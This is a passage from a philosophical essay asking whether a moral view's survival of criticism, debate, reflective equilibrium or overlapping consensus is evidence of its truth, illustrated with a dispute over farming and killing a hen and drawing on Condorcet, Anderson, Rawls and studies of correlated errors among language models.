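Prior knowledge probably explains part of the difference. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, and on average found no consistent advantage for the truth unless the model tended to avoid misleading people. Jones and colleagues also found almost no advantage among unsure people. People who know more about a subject can compare a false claim with what they know and ask questions the persuader may not be able to answer.

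An opponent can ask that question on the listener's behalf. This may be why debate helped the judges of COVID-19 claims but a lone adviser didn't. Asking helps only if the opponent knows what to ask and the judge understands why the answer matters. The detective stories suggest that rhetoric can still sway some verdicts.

The persuader's skill also matters. GPT-5 did 13 points better than the human persuaders when arguing for the truth and 30 points better when arguing for a falsehood. This is consistent with skill helping incorrect views most, but the experiment was too small to establish that arguing for the truth was less of an advantage for GPT-5 than for humans. The effect may reverse when the opponent is also skilled, since Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

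It is fairly easy to arrange a debate on the farming claim with two skilled speakers and equal time, but harder to find a judge with the right kind of prior knowledge. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were confidently wrong usually changed their minds, perhaps because the adviser could explain the mathematics to them step by step. If Carl is confidently wrong about the hen, it isn't clear what anyone could explain to him in the same way. He may resist good arguments as firmly as Ruth resists bad ones, and to an observer both would look sure of themselves.

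## What a wider range of critics adds

An opponent helps a judge by asking questions, but she can ask only those she thinks of, and some won't occur to anyone with her background. Adding more critics can help, but how much depends on whether they would all miss the same questions.

### Ten critics, or one critic ten times

Suppose a correct view has a 95% chance of surviving any one critic's objections, and an incorrect view has a 70% chance. If the farming claim survives one critic, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.7, or about 1.4, and Ben's confidence rises from 50% to 58%.

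Surviving ten critics can be much stronger evidence than surviving one. If the critics find flaws independently, a correct view survives all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and an incorrect one with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, which gives a ratio of about 21. But if all ten always find the same flaws, the last nine add nothing and the ratio stays at 1.4. The table includes two cases in between.

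| Critics | Correct view survives | Incorrect view survives | Likelihood ratio | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten who always find the same flaws | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Two camps of five, each camp always finding the same flaws | 0.90 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 65% |
| Ten who are probably independent, with a 10% chance that they all find the same flaws | 0.63 | 0.10 | 6.6 | 87% |
| Ten independent critics | 0.60 | 0.03 | 21 | 95% |

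In the third row, Ben is nearly sure that the critics are independent, and the ratio still falls by two-thirds. An incorrect view hardly ever survives ten independent critics, so when one does survive ten critics, it is usually because they weren't independent. Adding more critics wouldn't help much, because on these assumptions no number of them can raise the ratio above about 7.

A large panel also rejects more correct views. Four in ten correct views fail against at least one of ten independent critics, so if the farming claim fails against any of the ten, Ben's confidence should drop only to 29%, compared with 14% if it fails against a lone critic.

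Critics who have never met can still share a blind spot. Ten philosophers from the same department might not think to ask what else anyone could grow on a wet hillside, which a sheep farmer might ask. Even ten critics with nothing in common have to persuade the same judge. If no argument could get Ruth, the judge, to accept killing a healthy hen, the farming claim may survive all ten critics for that reason alone.

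### Condorcet's jury theorem

Independence is also the crucial assumption in a theorem about voting that the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. People vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows (kept odd to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 1.

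If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

A critic who is alone in noticing something important may be able to explain it to the judge, whereas a lone voter can be outvoted. So variety may be more useful among critics than among voters. Both groups still need independence, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it. Voters who never speak to each other may have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same concepts at school, or sat in the same hot room, so one voter's mistake is a sign that others have made it too.

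Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". They prove a more modest theorem, under which large groups can be wrong but still do better than small ones.

For example, suppose the shared evidence is fair on 80% of questions, and each voter gets those right 70% of the time. On the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 30% of the time. A single voter is right 62% of the time overall, and a majority of three 67%. A very large crowd is right about 80% of the time, because it gets nearly every question right when the evidence is fair and nearly every question wrong when it is misleading. If the evidence is misleading on questions about animals, perhaps because most voters grew up eating meat, a larger crowd is more likely to get those questions wrong.

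### Longino's four conditions

Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, asks what a community needs for criticism to make its conclusions more objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) sets out her argument that data never support a theory by themselves. Scientists need background assumptions to connect the two, and there is no evidence for some of these assumptions. In her view, criticism from other people is the only protection against assumptions that merely reflect someone's politics or taste.

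She sets four conditions. There must be venues for criticism, such as peer review. The community's beliefs must change over time in response to criticism. The standards for judging arguments must be public. And there must be "tempered equality of intellectual authority", which means that any perspective might contribute something, though people can lose their equal standing by refusing to engage with criticism.

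Longino was writing about science, but her conditions suit ethics because people can largely check whether a debate meets them without knowing which moral view is correct. Equality of authority requires the others to hear out the farmhand who has watched pigs for thirty years but can't define suffering. Public standards let someone ask why a witness to suffering should need to define it.

A community could meet all four conditions and still be wrong, because the conditions give critics a fair hearing but don't ensure that anyone will question a particular assumption. A town of cattle ranchers might hold open meetings, publish its rules of argument, listen to every visitor and revise its opinions regularly, yet never question the assumption that eating cattle is acceptable.

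Responding to criticism can also make critics more alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kevin Zollman's mathematical models of scientists who share their results. When each scientist heard from only two neighbours, the community was slower to agree but more likely to agree on the correct theory. When everyone heard from everyone, they could all settle permanently on the wrong one. Later work found that this effect can disappear in larger communities, or when one theory is clearly better than the other, so it isn't a general argument for keeping critics apart. Still, someone organising a debate on farming could easily ask the critics to write down their objections before they meet.

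### What debate missed about slavery

Condorcet was an abolitionist, and his views on slavery show what a careful reasoner can miss. He held that slavery violated human rights, but he wanted to end it so gradually that most people born into slavery in his day would have remained slaves for decades. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suspects bias, pointing out in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) that he thought women should have equal rights immediately. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Anderson traces the mistake to his isolation from enslaved people. He imagined that, if freed, they would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former owners could teach them to use freedom responsibly.

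One of Anderson's main cases is Britain, where an organised campaign against the slave trade began in 1787. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. She starts with John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of her lecture, describes him as a deeply religious slave-ship captain who had no scruples about his trade. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

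Anderson thinks that people with unchecked power over others find it very hard to distinguish what is right from what they want. Argument can change some of their minds, but she doubts it is enough. People who privately think a practice is wrong may still go along with it because everyone expects them to.

Enslaved people supplied evidence that the debaters lacked. In the United States, slaveholders argued at length that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves continually escaped north, while free workers did not go south in comparable numbers asking to be enslaved. In Britain, the former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote books that helped refute claims that Africans were naturally slavish or incapable. Black abolitionists also corrected their white allies by demanding full political and legal rights rather than the pity and protection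 those allies tended to ask for.

Slaves in the French Caribbean and the American South made people in power pay attention by breaking tools, escaping and fighting back. The authorities eventually granted them some rights, including a right to make formal complaints about abuse. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that after emancipation, freed people gained more freedom at work by contesting the terms of their work than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them.

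On this account, a false view can survive a long debate because the people it harms aren't taking part. Slaveholders could keep saying that slaves were content as long as the only people contradicting them had never been slaves. More critics who had never been slaves would have added little, just as more jurors add little when they have all heard the same misleading witness. And if the critics have no power, those who benefit from a practice can debate it indefinitely without changing it.

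Anderson claims that people should have more confidence in conclusions they reach by including the oppressed, not that including them guarantees the right answer. Mass protest can't be proof by itself, since social movements can be reactionary too. She also assumes that right and wrong depend on principles everybody could agree to, so each escape from slavery is direct evidence that slavery isn't something everyone can accept. Someone who thinks moral truth is independent of agreement would treat an escape as evidence of what slavery was like, and would need a further premise to conclude that it was wrong, though hardly anyone today would dispute that premise.

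Animals can't take part in a debate about farming. A pig that keeps trying to get out of its crate still gives some evidence about the crate, much as an enslaved person's escape gave evidence about the plantation. But a hen that dies painlessly and without warning gives no evidence either way, so Ruth and Carl can't settle their disagreement by looking at how animals behave.

### An objection about Britain

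Tam agrees that excluding people can distort moral reasoning but denies that this explains what happened in Britain. The great majority of campaigners between 1787 and 1807 were white Britons. Enslaved people in the colonies could not take part directly or as equals, and black abolitionists were a small minority of the movement. Slaves have rebelled throughout history, so rebellion alone doesn't explain why the breakthrough came in those twenty years. (Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, connects the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath.)

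Tam also argues that most of the British public already knew slavery was wrong. Defenders of the trade mostly avoided moral questions and appealed to the country's economic interests. In her view, the campaign succeeded by persuading people that the trade dishonoured Britain.

If Tam is right, the view that the slave trade was morally acceptable had lost the debate in Britain, yet the trade continued. So a practice continuing for decades is poor evidence that the arguments for it have held up. People could likewise accept the farming claim and still buy bacon because their friends do.

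Her objection does less to weaken Anderson's point about missing evidence. Tam accepts that slave uprisings won over some former sailors and slaveholders who became activists, and that British abolitionists took many of their arguments from conversations with former slaves. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) credits abolition both to activists in Britain and to resistance by enslaved people. American slaveholders, unlike most of their British counterparts, did argue that slavery was good for slaves.

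### Do many AI critics count as many?

Researchers can now easily test a moral view against a hundred LLM critics. The more often these critics make the same mistakes, the fewer independent critics they amount to. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving them questions with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies,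 so replacing weak critics with strong ones may make a panel less varied.

Two papers also found that language models tend to make the same errors. When models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

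With a correlation that high, adding models helps little. If ten forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors correlate at 0.77, their average forecast is only about as good as the average of 1.3 independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, it is about as good as the average of 3.6. But some shared error in forecasting doesn't come from poor judgment, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly thought it unlikely is wrong.

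Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied models that score essays, conversations and other texts against written criteria, including one called Jev. On the verdicts where Jev was most confident and disagreed with human raters, three LLMs gave the same verdict as Jev 96% of the time, even though Jev gives only probabilities and, unlike an LLM that explains itself, writes no reasoning. Independent errors would have produced about 50% agreement.

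The models and the people may have disagreed partly because the raters followed conventions they never wrote down, in which case the models weren't simply mistaken. The same doubt would arise in ethics. If ten LLMs gave the same verdict on the hen and most people disagreed, that verdict might reflect something that people miss, or a prejudice that the LLMs all learned from the same books.

The Colombian study also shows that voting can discard correct answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model, at 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, though perhaps sometimes by luck. A debate might do better than a vote if the model with the right answer could explain it to a judge. Experiments by Carro and colleagues hint at this, since incorrect minorities in mixed panels of models gave in more often than correct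 ones.

All of these studies count shared answers, but two critics who would give the same answer might still raise different objections. An LLM that favours the farming claim can still look for problems with it when its job is to attack the other side, but a critic is unlikely to attack a premise it accepts. Ben could count the distinct objections the LLMs raise instead of the number of critics. If a hundred LLMs raise the same four objections, he might learn more from one conversation with a slaughterhouse worker.

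### Philosophers who still disagree

Professional philosophers have had far longer than any LLM to hear each other's objections, but the 2020 PhilPapers survey found them still divided about eating animals. The most popular answer, that eating meat is permissible, had only 48% support. If only one of the answers is correct, philosophical debate has led at most 48% of the respondents to it.

Condorcet's theorem suggests a further test. Roughly 44% of philosophers thought eating meat wasn't permissible, against the 48% who thought it was. If philosophers were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, about 60% of those who took a side would take the same one. The actual split is close to even, so either philosophers are hardly more reliable than chance on this question, or many of them share the same errors.

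One could conclude that debate doesn't find moral truth. These critics are skilled and well informed, have published their objections, and have had decades to reply. If debate led people to the truth, the argument goes, more of them would agree by now.

Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, draws a milder conclusion and recommends holding moral views tentatively rather than giving them up. He thinks that when a thoughtful and decent person still disagrees, that is a reason to doubt one's own moral judgment. Many people think they can ignore a disagreement once they have checked their reasoning, but Nguyen objects that the checking relies on the same judgment. He compares moral disagreement to a laboratory result that another scientist can't reproduce.

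If that is right, Ben should take the remaining opponents into account when he judges what the farming claim's survival shows. How they reached their view matters more than how many of them there are. Agreement among five philosophers who arrived at a view separately is stronger evidence for it than agreement among fifty who learned it from the same teacher.

A defender of debate can point out that surveys ask about questions that are still open. Few people would ask philosophers today whether slavery is permissible, although educated people once argued about it at length. Surveys therefore leave out settled disputes, which makes debate look less successful than it has been. Even people who disagree about the deepest moral questions sometimes agree on political principles. But agreement on slavery doesn't show that debate produced it, as the dispute between Anderson and Tam makes clear.

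Some of the disagreement may also be about facts. Two philosophers who differ over eating fish may actually disagree about whether fish feel pain, which biologists may eventually settle. Factual disagreement could explain much of the dispute about fish or insects, but less of the dispute about pigs, since nearly everyone in the debate accepts that pigs can suffer. It doesn't explain Ruth and Carl's disagreement over the hen at all.

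Another reply is that open argument about ethics is young. People have written about ethics for millennia, but for much of that time religious and political authorities limited what they could safely conclude, and few of the writers were women, slaves or labourers. Perhaps philosophers will converge after a few more centuries of open argument. That would vindicate debate as a method in the long run, but it would make a view's survival to date weaker evidence that it is correct. If the best objections are still to come, neither the farming claim nor its denial has been tested against them.

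## Revising principles and judgments until they fit: reflective equilibrium

A philosopher who can't answer an objection can change her view so that the objection no longer applies, and then check that the new view fits with her other beliefs. This is like debating herself, except that she may change sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this method the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

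### From logic to ethics

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of logic. He answered that people test rules against the particular inferences they accept, and test inferences against the rules. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

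John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's considered judgments, principles and background theories fit together after the person has revised each in light of the others. A considered judgment is a moral judgment that someone makes calmly, with the relevant information and without obvious bias.

Rawls also left out judgments that people make hesitantly. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks this is a mistake. Suppose one principle agrees with ten judgments that someone holds weakly, and a rival agrees with only one judgment, which she holds firmly. If she discards the weak judgments at the start, only the rival has a judgment in its favor, though she might have preferred the first principle after weighing everything.

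In the narrow version of the method, people look for principles that match their starting judgments and make only minor corrections. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred and Norman Daniels developed in 1979, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from philosophy and the sciences.

### Three rounds with the farming claim

Ruth thinks it is wrong to kill even a hen that has lived well. To explain why, she tries the principle that it is wrong to kill animals for food when other food is available. The principle also supports the farming claim, since farmers who raise animals for food usually kill them.

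Then Ruth thinks of mussels. They are animals, but they have no brain, and she sees nothing wrong with farming them. She is surer of this than of her principle, so she limits the principle to animals that can feel. She has to limit the farming claim in the same way, so she now holds that raising animals for food is wrong if the animals can feel and other food is available.

In the second round, a critic points out that ploughs and harvesters kill mice. Mice can feel, so Ruth's principle seems to forbid bread as well, at least if she could grow her own vegetables by hand. The objection shows that her beliefs don't fit together, but it doesn't show which of them is false. She has several ways to respond:

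| What Ruth could give up | What she would say instead | What it would cost her |
|---|---|---|
| The factual claim | Harvests kill hardly any mice | She would need evidence |
| Her judgment about bread | Eating bread is wrong too | She finds this very hard to believe |
| Part of her principle | It is wrong to raise animals that can feel in order to kill them | She must explain why the purpose matters |
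| The whole principle | Killing the hen is wrong for another reason, or isn't wrong | She must start again |

Ruth chooses the third. She may have invented it just to save her view, so she looks for support elsewhere. She believes a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, even if it might shorten the patient's life, but may not give morphine in order to kill. This judgment suggests a general theory on which intending a death is worse than merely foreseeing it. Daniels requires background theories to have this kind of independent support. The theory would add nothing to Ruth's case if her only reason for holding it were that it let her go on eating bread.

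In the third round, Ruth reconsiders her judgment that farming trout is fine. She has always held it because she assumed that fish don't feel pain, but she reads some biology that convinces her they probably do. She also notices that her uncle owns a trout farm, which may have influenced her. She keeps the principle and gives up her judgment about trout.

As far as Ruth can tell, her beliefs about farming now fit with each other and with everything else she believes. The next objection may upset that fit, since on Rawls's view even people's firmest convictions are "provisional fixed points".

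In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) give a longer example in which a woman named Oona starts with six judgments about economic justice. She sets one aside because it may come from envy of the rich, rewords four, and keeps only one unchanged. So the view that reaches equilibrium may not be the one its holder set out to test. For example, the original farming claim, which covered mussels, failed in Ruth's first round.

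### Coherent and false

A set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave the example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. Some people might bet accordingly and accept a rule that supports such bets, so that their rule and judgments agree.

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, defend the method against this and the other main objections. They reply that in the wide version, gamblers must also make their rule fit with probability theory, and the rule contradicts it. This reply works for coins because probability theory is well supported, but Ruth has no equally well-supported theory about killing hens.

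Beisbart and Brun also accept that agreement among beliefs can only increase credibility that some of them already have. Suppose three independent judgments of Ruth's support her principle, and she would be 1.5 times as likely to make each of them if the principle were correct as if it were not. Together they multiply the odds that it is correct by 1.5³, or about 3.4, which raises a confidence of 50% to 77%. But if she would be just as likely to make them either way, the confidence would stay at 50% however many she made. Beisbart and Brun leave other theories to explain which judgments have credibility of their own, and Ben would most like to know whether Ruth's do.

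They concede even more about truth, since they don't think the method provides the kind of justification that knowledge requires. They think it helps people use a theory to understand a subject, and for that purpose the theory's simplicity and ease of use also matter. Kauppinen and Hirvelä similarly doubt that even the best version of the method ensures that the resulting beliefs are likely to be true. They recommend it as a way to understand, for example, why bombing civilians is wrong and what would have to change for it not to be wrong.

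These are good reasons to use the method. But Ben wants to know whether the farming claim is correct, and neither of these careful defences promises that reaching equilibrium makes a view likely to be correct. (A constructivist might say that fitting together in the right way is what makes it correct.)

### Where the starting judgments come from

Peter Singer suggested in 1974 that all our particular moral judgments might come from "discarded religious systems", warped views of sex, or customs that groups once needed to survive. Richard Brandt worried that the method only reshuffles people's prejudices. Experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman give such doubts some support. They found that the order and wording of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

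Defenders reply that people can use these findings as background theories when they revise their views. For example, some critics think people draw distinctions like Ruth's, between intended and foreseen deaths, because they react more strongly to harm that someone causes up close, and distance seems morally irrelevant. If Ruth became convinced that this was why she drew hers, she would have to reconsider her view about the mice.

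Singer complains that a method able to absorb any criticism in this way is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, largely agrees but says that it does rule out deciding in advance that a whole class of judgments is justified or doesn't count. Kauppinen and Hirvelä raise the more practical problem that people can't correct for a bias they have never heard of. On her own, Ruth might never have noticed her uncle's influence.

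The most general doubt about our moral judgments comes from evolution. Vavova sets out the argument in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*. Evolution influenced our moral beliefs, and it favours beliefs that help creatures survive and reproduce, whether or not they are true. That influence alone doesn't make our moral beliefs suspect, because evolution also shaped our beliefs about tigers, and people with false beliefs about tigers tended to get killed. The argument also needs the premise that true moral beliefs differ from the ones that help us survive and reproduce. This is plausible, since hardly anyone thinks that morality requires us to have as many children as possible. The conclusion is that our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken.

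Vavova replies with a dilemma about whether we may rely on any moral claims when we answer this argument. If we may assume, for instance, that pain is bad, we can see that evolution got some things right and use those to correct the rest. If we may not assume any moral claims, we have no idea what morality requires, so we can't say that true moral beliefs differ from useful ones, which is a premise the argument depends on.

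One objection to the second half of the dilemma is that we can sometimes tell that a method is unreliable without knowing any of the answers. Someone who guesses who the 19th American president was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat should expect to be wrong. Vavova answers that this person does know something relevant, which is that the draw has no connection with who was president. We couldn't show that evolution has no such connection with morality without assuming something about what morality requires.

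The dilemma removes a reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken but, as Vavova says, it doesn't show that they are reliable. It is most helpful where pain is involved. A panel of critics who have all inherited an indifference to pigs could start from the badness of their own pain and ask why a pig's pain should matter less. This won't settle anything between Ruth and Carl, because their hen dies painlessly.

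### Ruth's equilibrium and Carl's

Carl thinks killing the hen is all right. He could adopt the principle that killing is wrong only if the victim has plans or will one day have them, which protects babies but not hens. His beliefs about mussels, mice and trout fit this principle easily, so his equilibrium could be as coherent as Ruth's.

Beisbart and Brun don't see this as a flaw in the method. Two people can start from different judgments, accept different background theories, or resolve the same conflict in a different order, and each can be justified in believing the conclusion they reach. Physicists face a similar situation in quantum mechanics, where each rival theory does better by some standards and worse by others. Scanlon suggests that people in Ruth and Carl's position go back to where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice. Folke Tersman is more optimistic.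 He argues that once beliefs are coherent enough, it is virtually impossible for one person to be justified in believing something while another is justified in denying it.

But even if Ruth and Carl are both justified, they can't both be right about the hen. If views like hers and views like his reach equilibrium equally often, then reaching it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Likewise, surviving debate gives no reason to prefer a claim to its denial if both survive equally often.

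Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) argue that the method can also support repugnant views. They imagine a person whose starting judgments include "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly", and who still believes this in equilibrium. They think this belief would be unreasonable however well it fit the person's other beliefs, and conclude that the method is too permissive about starting judgments.

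Yuri Cath replies that a single judgment like this wouldn't last, because it would conflict with nearly everything else the person thought about killing. It could survive only with the support of many other terrible judgments, and probably terrible background theories. Cath doubts that someone who held all those beliefs would be unreasonable as well as very wrong. Kauppinen and Hirvelä add that this person has at least done all she could to test her belief, unlike someone who holds it without thinking.

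One could instead exclude unreasonable judgments from the start, but someone would have to decide which ones are unreasonable. Excluding the judgment that random killing is acceptable seems safe enough. But excluding either Ruth's or Carl's judgment about the hen would settle their dispute before they began.

Cath's reply may excuse the killer, but it doesn't help Ben, because it implies that a false view can reach equilibrium if enough other false views support it. Slaveholders who believed falsehoods about race had false background theories that supported their view of slavery.

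### Formal models

Simple versions of this process can run on a computer. In *Debate Dynamics*, Betz (2013) used simulations to study whether argument brings people closer to agreement and to the truth. In his framework, a position marks each sentence in a list as true or false, and arguments are logical relations among the sentences. A valid argument rules out every position that marks its premises true and its conclusion false.

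There are eight ways to mark the sentences "Killing is wrong only if the victim has plans", "Hens have no plans" and "Killing a hen is wrong" as true or false. The first two together imply that the third is false, so this argument rules out marking all three true and leaves the other seven positions.

An agent who held the excluded position has to move, and in the model it makes as few changes as possible, which here means changing its mind about any one of the three sentences. If each of the seven remaining positions is equally likely to be the truth, the agent was wrong about 1.71 sentences on average before it moved and is wrong about 1.57 afterwards. So the argument helps a little on average, but it can also do harm. If the agent was wrong only about the first sentence and picks one at random to change, it has a two in three chance of picking one of the others and ending up wrong about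 two.

Betz measures how much the arguments constrain the debate by its inferential density:

D = (n − log₂ σ) / n

Here n is the number of sentences and σ is the number of positions that the arguments have not ruled out. D is 0 when there are no arguments, about 0.06 in the example, and 1 when only one position is left, which must be the true one because valid arguments never rule out the true position.

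Betz simulated some debates with random arguments, some in which agents shared background knowledge, and some in which they chose their arguments strategically. Agents generally moved closer to the truth as density increased. This result depends on large assumptions: one position is true from the start, every argument is valid, and agents notice and repair contradictions. Human critics sometimes offer invalid arguments, and people sometimes accept them. *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics* (2022) describes a less idealized model, in which the agents are language models that argue in English.

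Even valid arguments may polarize people. Suppose the arguments rule out every position except Ruth's and Carl's. People who held positions in between must now adopt one of those two, and they will keep it until someone finds a new argument or new evidence.

In 2021, Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun used the same framework to model reflective equilibrium itself. They score each combination of a theory and a set of judgments:

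score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's consequences agree with the current judgments. Systematicity measures how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles. Faithfulness measures how close the current judgments are to the person's initial ones. The weights on these three measures, a, s and f, add up to 1. The process finds the best theory for the current judgments, then the best judgments for that theory, and repeats until neither changes.

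The weights given to account, systematicity and faithfulness can decide the outcome. Suppose Ruth's theory scores 0.5 for systematicity whether or not she keeps her judgment about trout. If she keeps it, she scores 0.9 for account and 1 for faithfulness. If she gives it up, she scores 1 for account and 0.8 for faithfulness. With weights of 0.5 for account, 0.3 for systematicity and 0.2 for faithfulness, giving it up has the higher total, 0.81 to 0.80. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, keeping it does, 0.81 to 0.79. Logic doesn't determine which weights are right, and none of the three quantities measures truth.

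Olivier Cailloux and Yves Meinard (2020) designed a different model to help people make decisions. They define a person's deliberated judgment as, roughly, the views she would hold after considering all the arguments and counterarguments. A view belongs to it if she has an argument for the view and no counterargument would lead her to abandon that argument. Researchers could test a prediction about Ruth's deliberated judgment by giving her the counterarguments most likely to change her mind. But the result would only tell them about Ruth, and Carl's deliberated judgment might be the opposite.

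### Revising a view or defending it

In a debate, Ruth would have had to defend her original claim about farming, even as applied to mussels, or retreat to a narrower one without admitting it. On her own, she could admit the mistake and correct it. As Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) point out, everyone in a debate benefits from reaching true beliefs, but changing one's mind has a personal downside, so each debater has an incentive to leave it to the others.

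The method also lets Ruth learn from things other than arguments. Knight thinks a film can be a legitimate influence if it fills a gap in someone's experience, as when a middle-class white man watches one about the lives of black working-class women. Similarly, if Ruth has only seen farms in pictures on food packaging, she may need to visit one. A judge should probably still be wary of a slaughterhouse film that uses music to stir emotion.

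But if Ruth can repair her view after every objection, some version of it will always survive, whether or not it is correct. The objection about mice also can't count as a test of a principle that she worded specifically to avoid it, just as Mayo's Texan gets no credit for hitting a bull's-eye that he painted around the bullet holes. The revised principle needs to face new objections.

If Ruth thinks of all the objections herself, her claim's survival in a debate is probably better evidence for it than its survival in her own reflection, because an opponent will look for flaws that she would rather not find. But if she writes the claim down first and then hears from real critics the same objections an opponent would raise, its survival in reflective equilibrium is better evidence. A debater defends the claim whether or not she still believes it, and has to answer only the objections that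 come up. Ruth is free to drop the claim, and she also has to make it fit with what she believes about medicine, fish and bread. An incorrect view therefore has more chances to fail, so long as it conflicts with something else she believes.

Ruth may still be too fond of her own view to judge it fairly. A judge with no stake could avoid this by listening to the debate and then working out her own equilibrium, instead of deciding who argued better.

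Kauppinen and Hirvelä expect someone in wide reflective equilibrium to be able to defend her beliefs as well as anyone can, since she has already considered the arguments against them. So if Ben learns that Ruth's view is in equilibrium and later that she defended it successfully in a debate, he shouldn't treat these as two independent pieces of evidence.

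## Agreement from different starting points: overlapping consensus

Ruth and Carl have each reached an equilibrium, and they still disagree about the hen. But suppose that Ruth is devoutly religious, Carl is not, and both think the state should let people practise any religion or none. John Rawls studied agreement of this kind. He declined to treat it as a sign of truth, though it is natural to think that a principle's acceptance by such different people counts in its favour.

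### Three reasons for toleration

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, starts from the view that people in a free society will never all share one religion or philosophy, because only an oppressive state could make them do so. So if citizens are to support a constitution willingly, it can't rest on Catholicism or on the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill. Rawls proposes basing it on an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for different moral or religious reasons.

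The agreement covers only a society's main political, social and economic institutions. In the version Rawls describes, its principles list certain basic rights and liberties, give them priority over the general good, and guarantee everyone enough material means to use them.

Rawls's example contains three views. One is the religious belief that faith must be free, so the state must tolerate other faiths. Another is a liberal moral philosophy like Kant's or Mill's, which supports toleration because it values autonomy or individuality. People who hold the third view don't derive toleration from any wider doctrine. They think political values such as fair cooperation are enough to support it and normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls compares the agreed principles to theorems that follow from different sets of premises.

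An overlapping consensus differs from a truce, such as a treaty that two hostile states may keep because breaking it would harm them too much, and that either might break if that changed. Rawls's test is whether each group would still support the principle if that group became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed, since both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. The test is hard to apply to people who have never been dominant, and they may not know themselves what they would do.

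Rawls thinks a truce can turn into a consensus over several generations. People accept toleration reluctantly, to stop a civil war, and then find that it works. Most have never worked out exactly how their politics fits with their religion. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise their religious beliefs rather than give up toleration. He suggests that it is hard to keep believing people are damned after cooperating with them on fair terms for a long time.

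### Who has to agree

The consensus doesn't have to include everyone. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) counts a doctrine as reasonable only if it accepts constitutional democracy and its idea of legitimate law. He thinks Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam can support constitutional democracy, but fundamentalism can't. He doesn't try to persuade people who see politics as a struggle to win the world for "the whole truth". In 1987 he also doubted that utilitarians could join the consensus, because restricting a few people's liberties might increase total welfare, though he hoped they would find a way to support the liberties as a means to welfare.

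Rawls claims that such a consensus makes a society stable, since no group is waiting for its chance to overturn the constitution. He also connects it to legitimacy, because he holds that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse. Kędziora (2019) points out in *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice* that a law can be legitimate in this sense and still be somewhat unjust.

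### Should Rawls have claimed truth?

Rawls considers whether reaching such an agreement would be enough to show that its principles are true, or at least very probably true. He declines to take that step, which he says is unnecessary and could interfere with the agreement. Carl couldn't join if the official reason for toleration were that God commands it, nor could Ruth if it were that God doesn't exist. Rawls therefore leaves each citizen to decide whether the principles are true, and why. He isn't a sceptic about moral truth, and he notes that official scepticism would also drive believers away.

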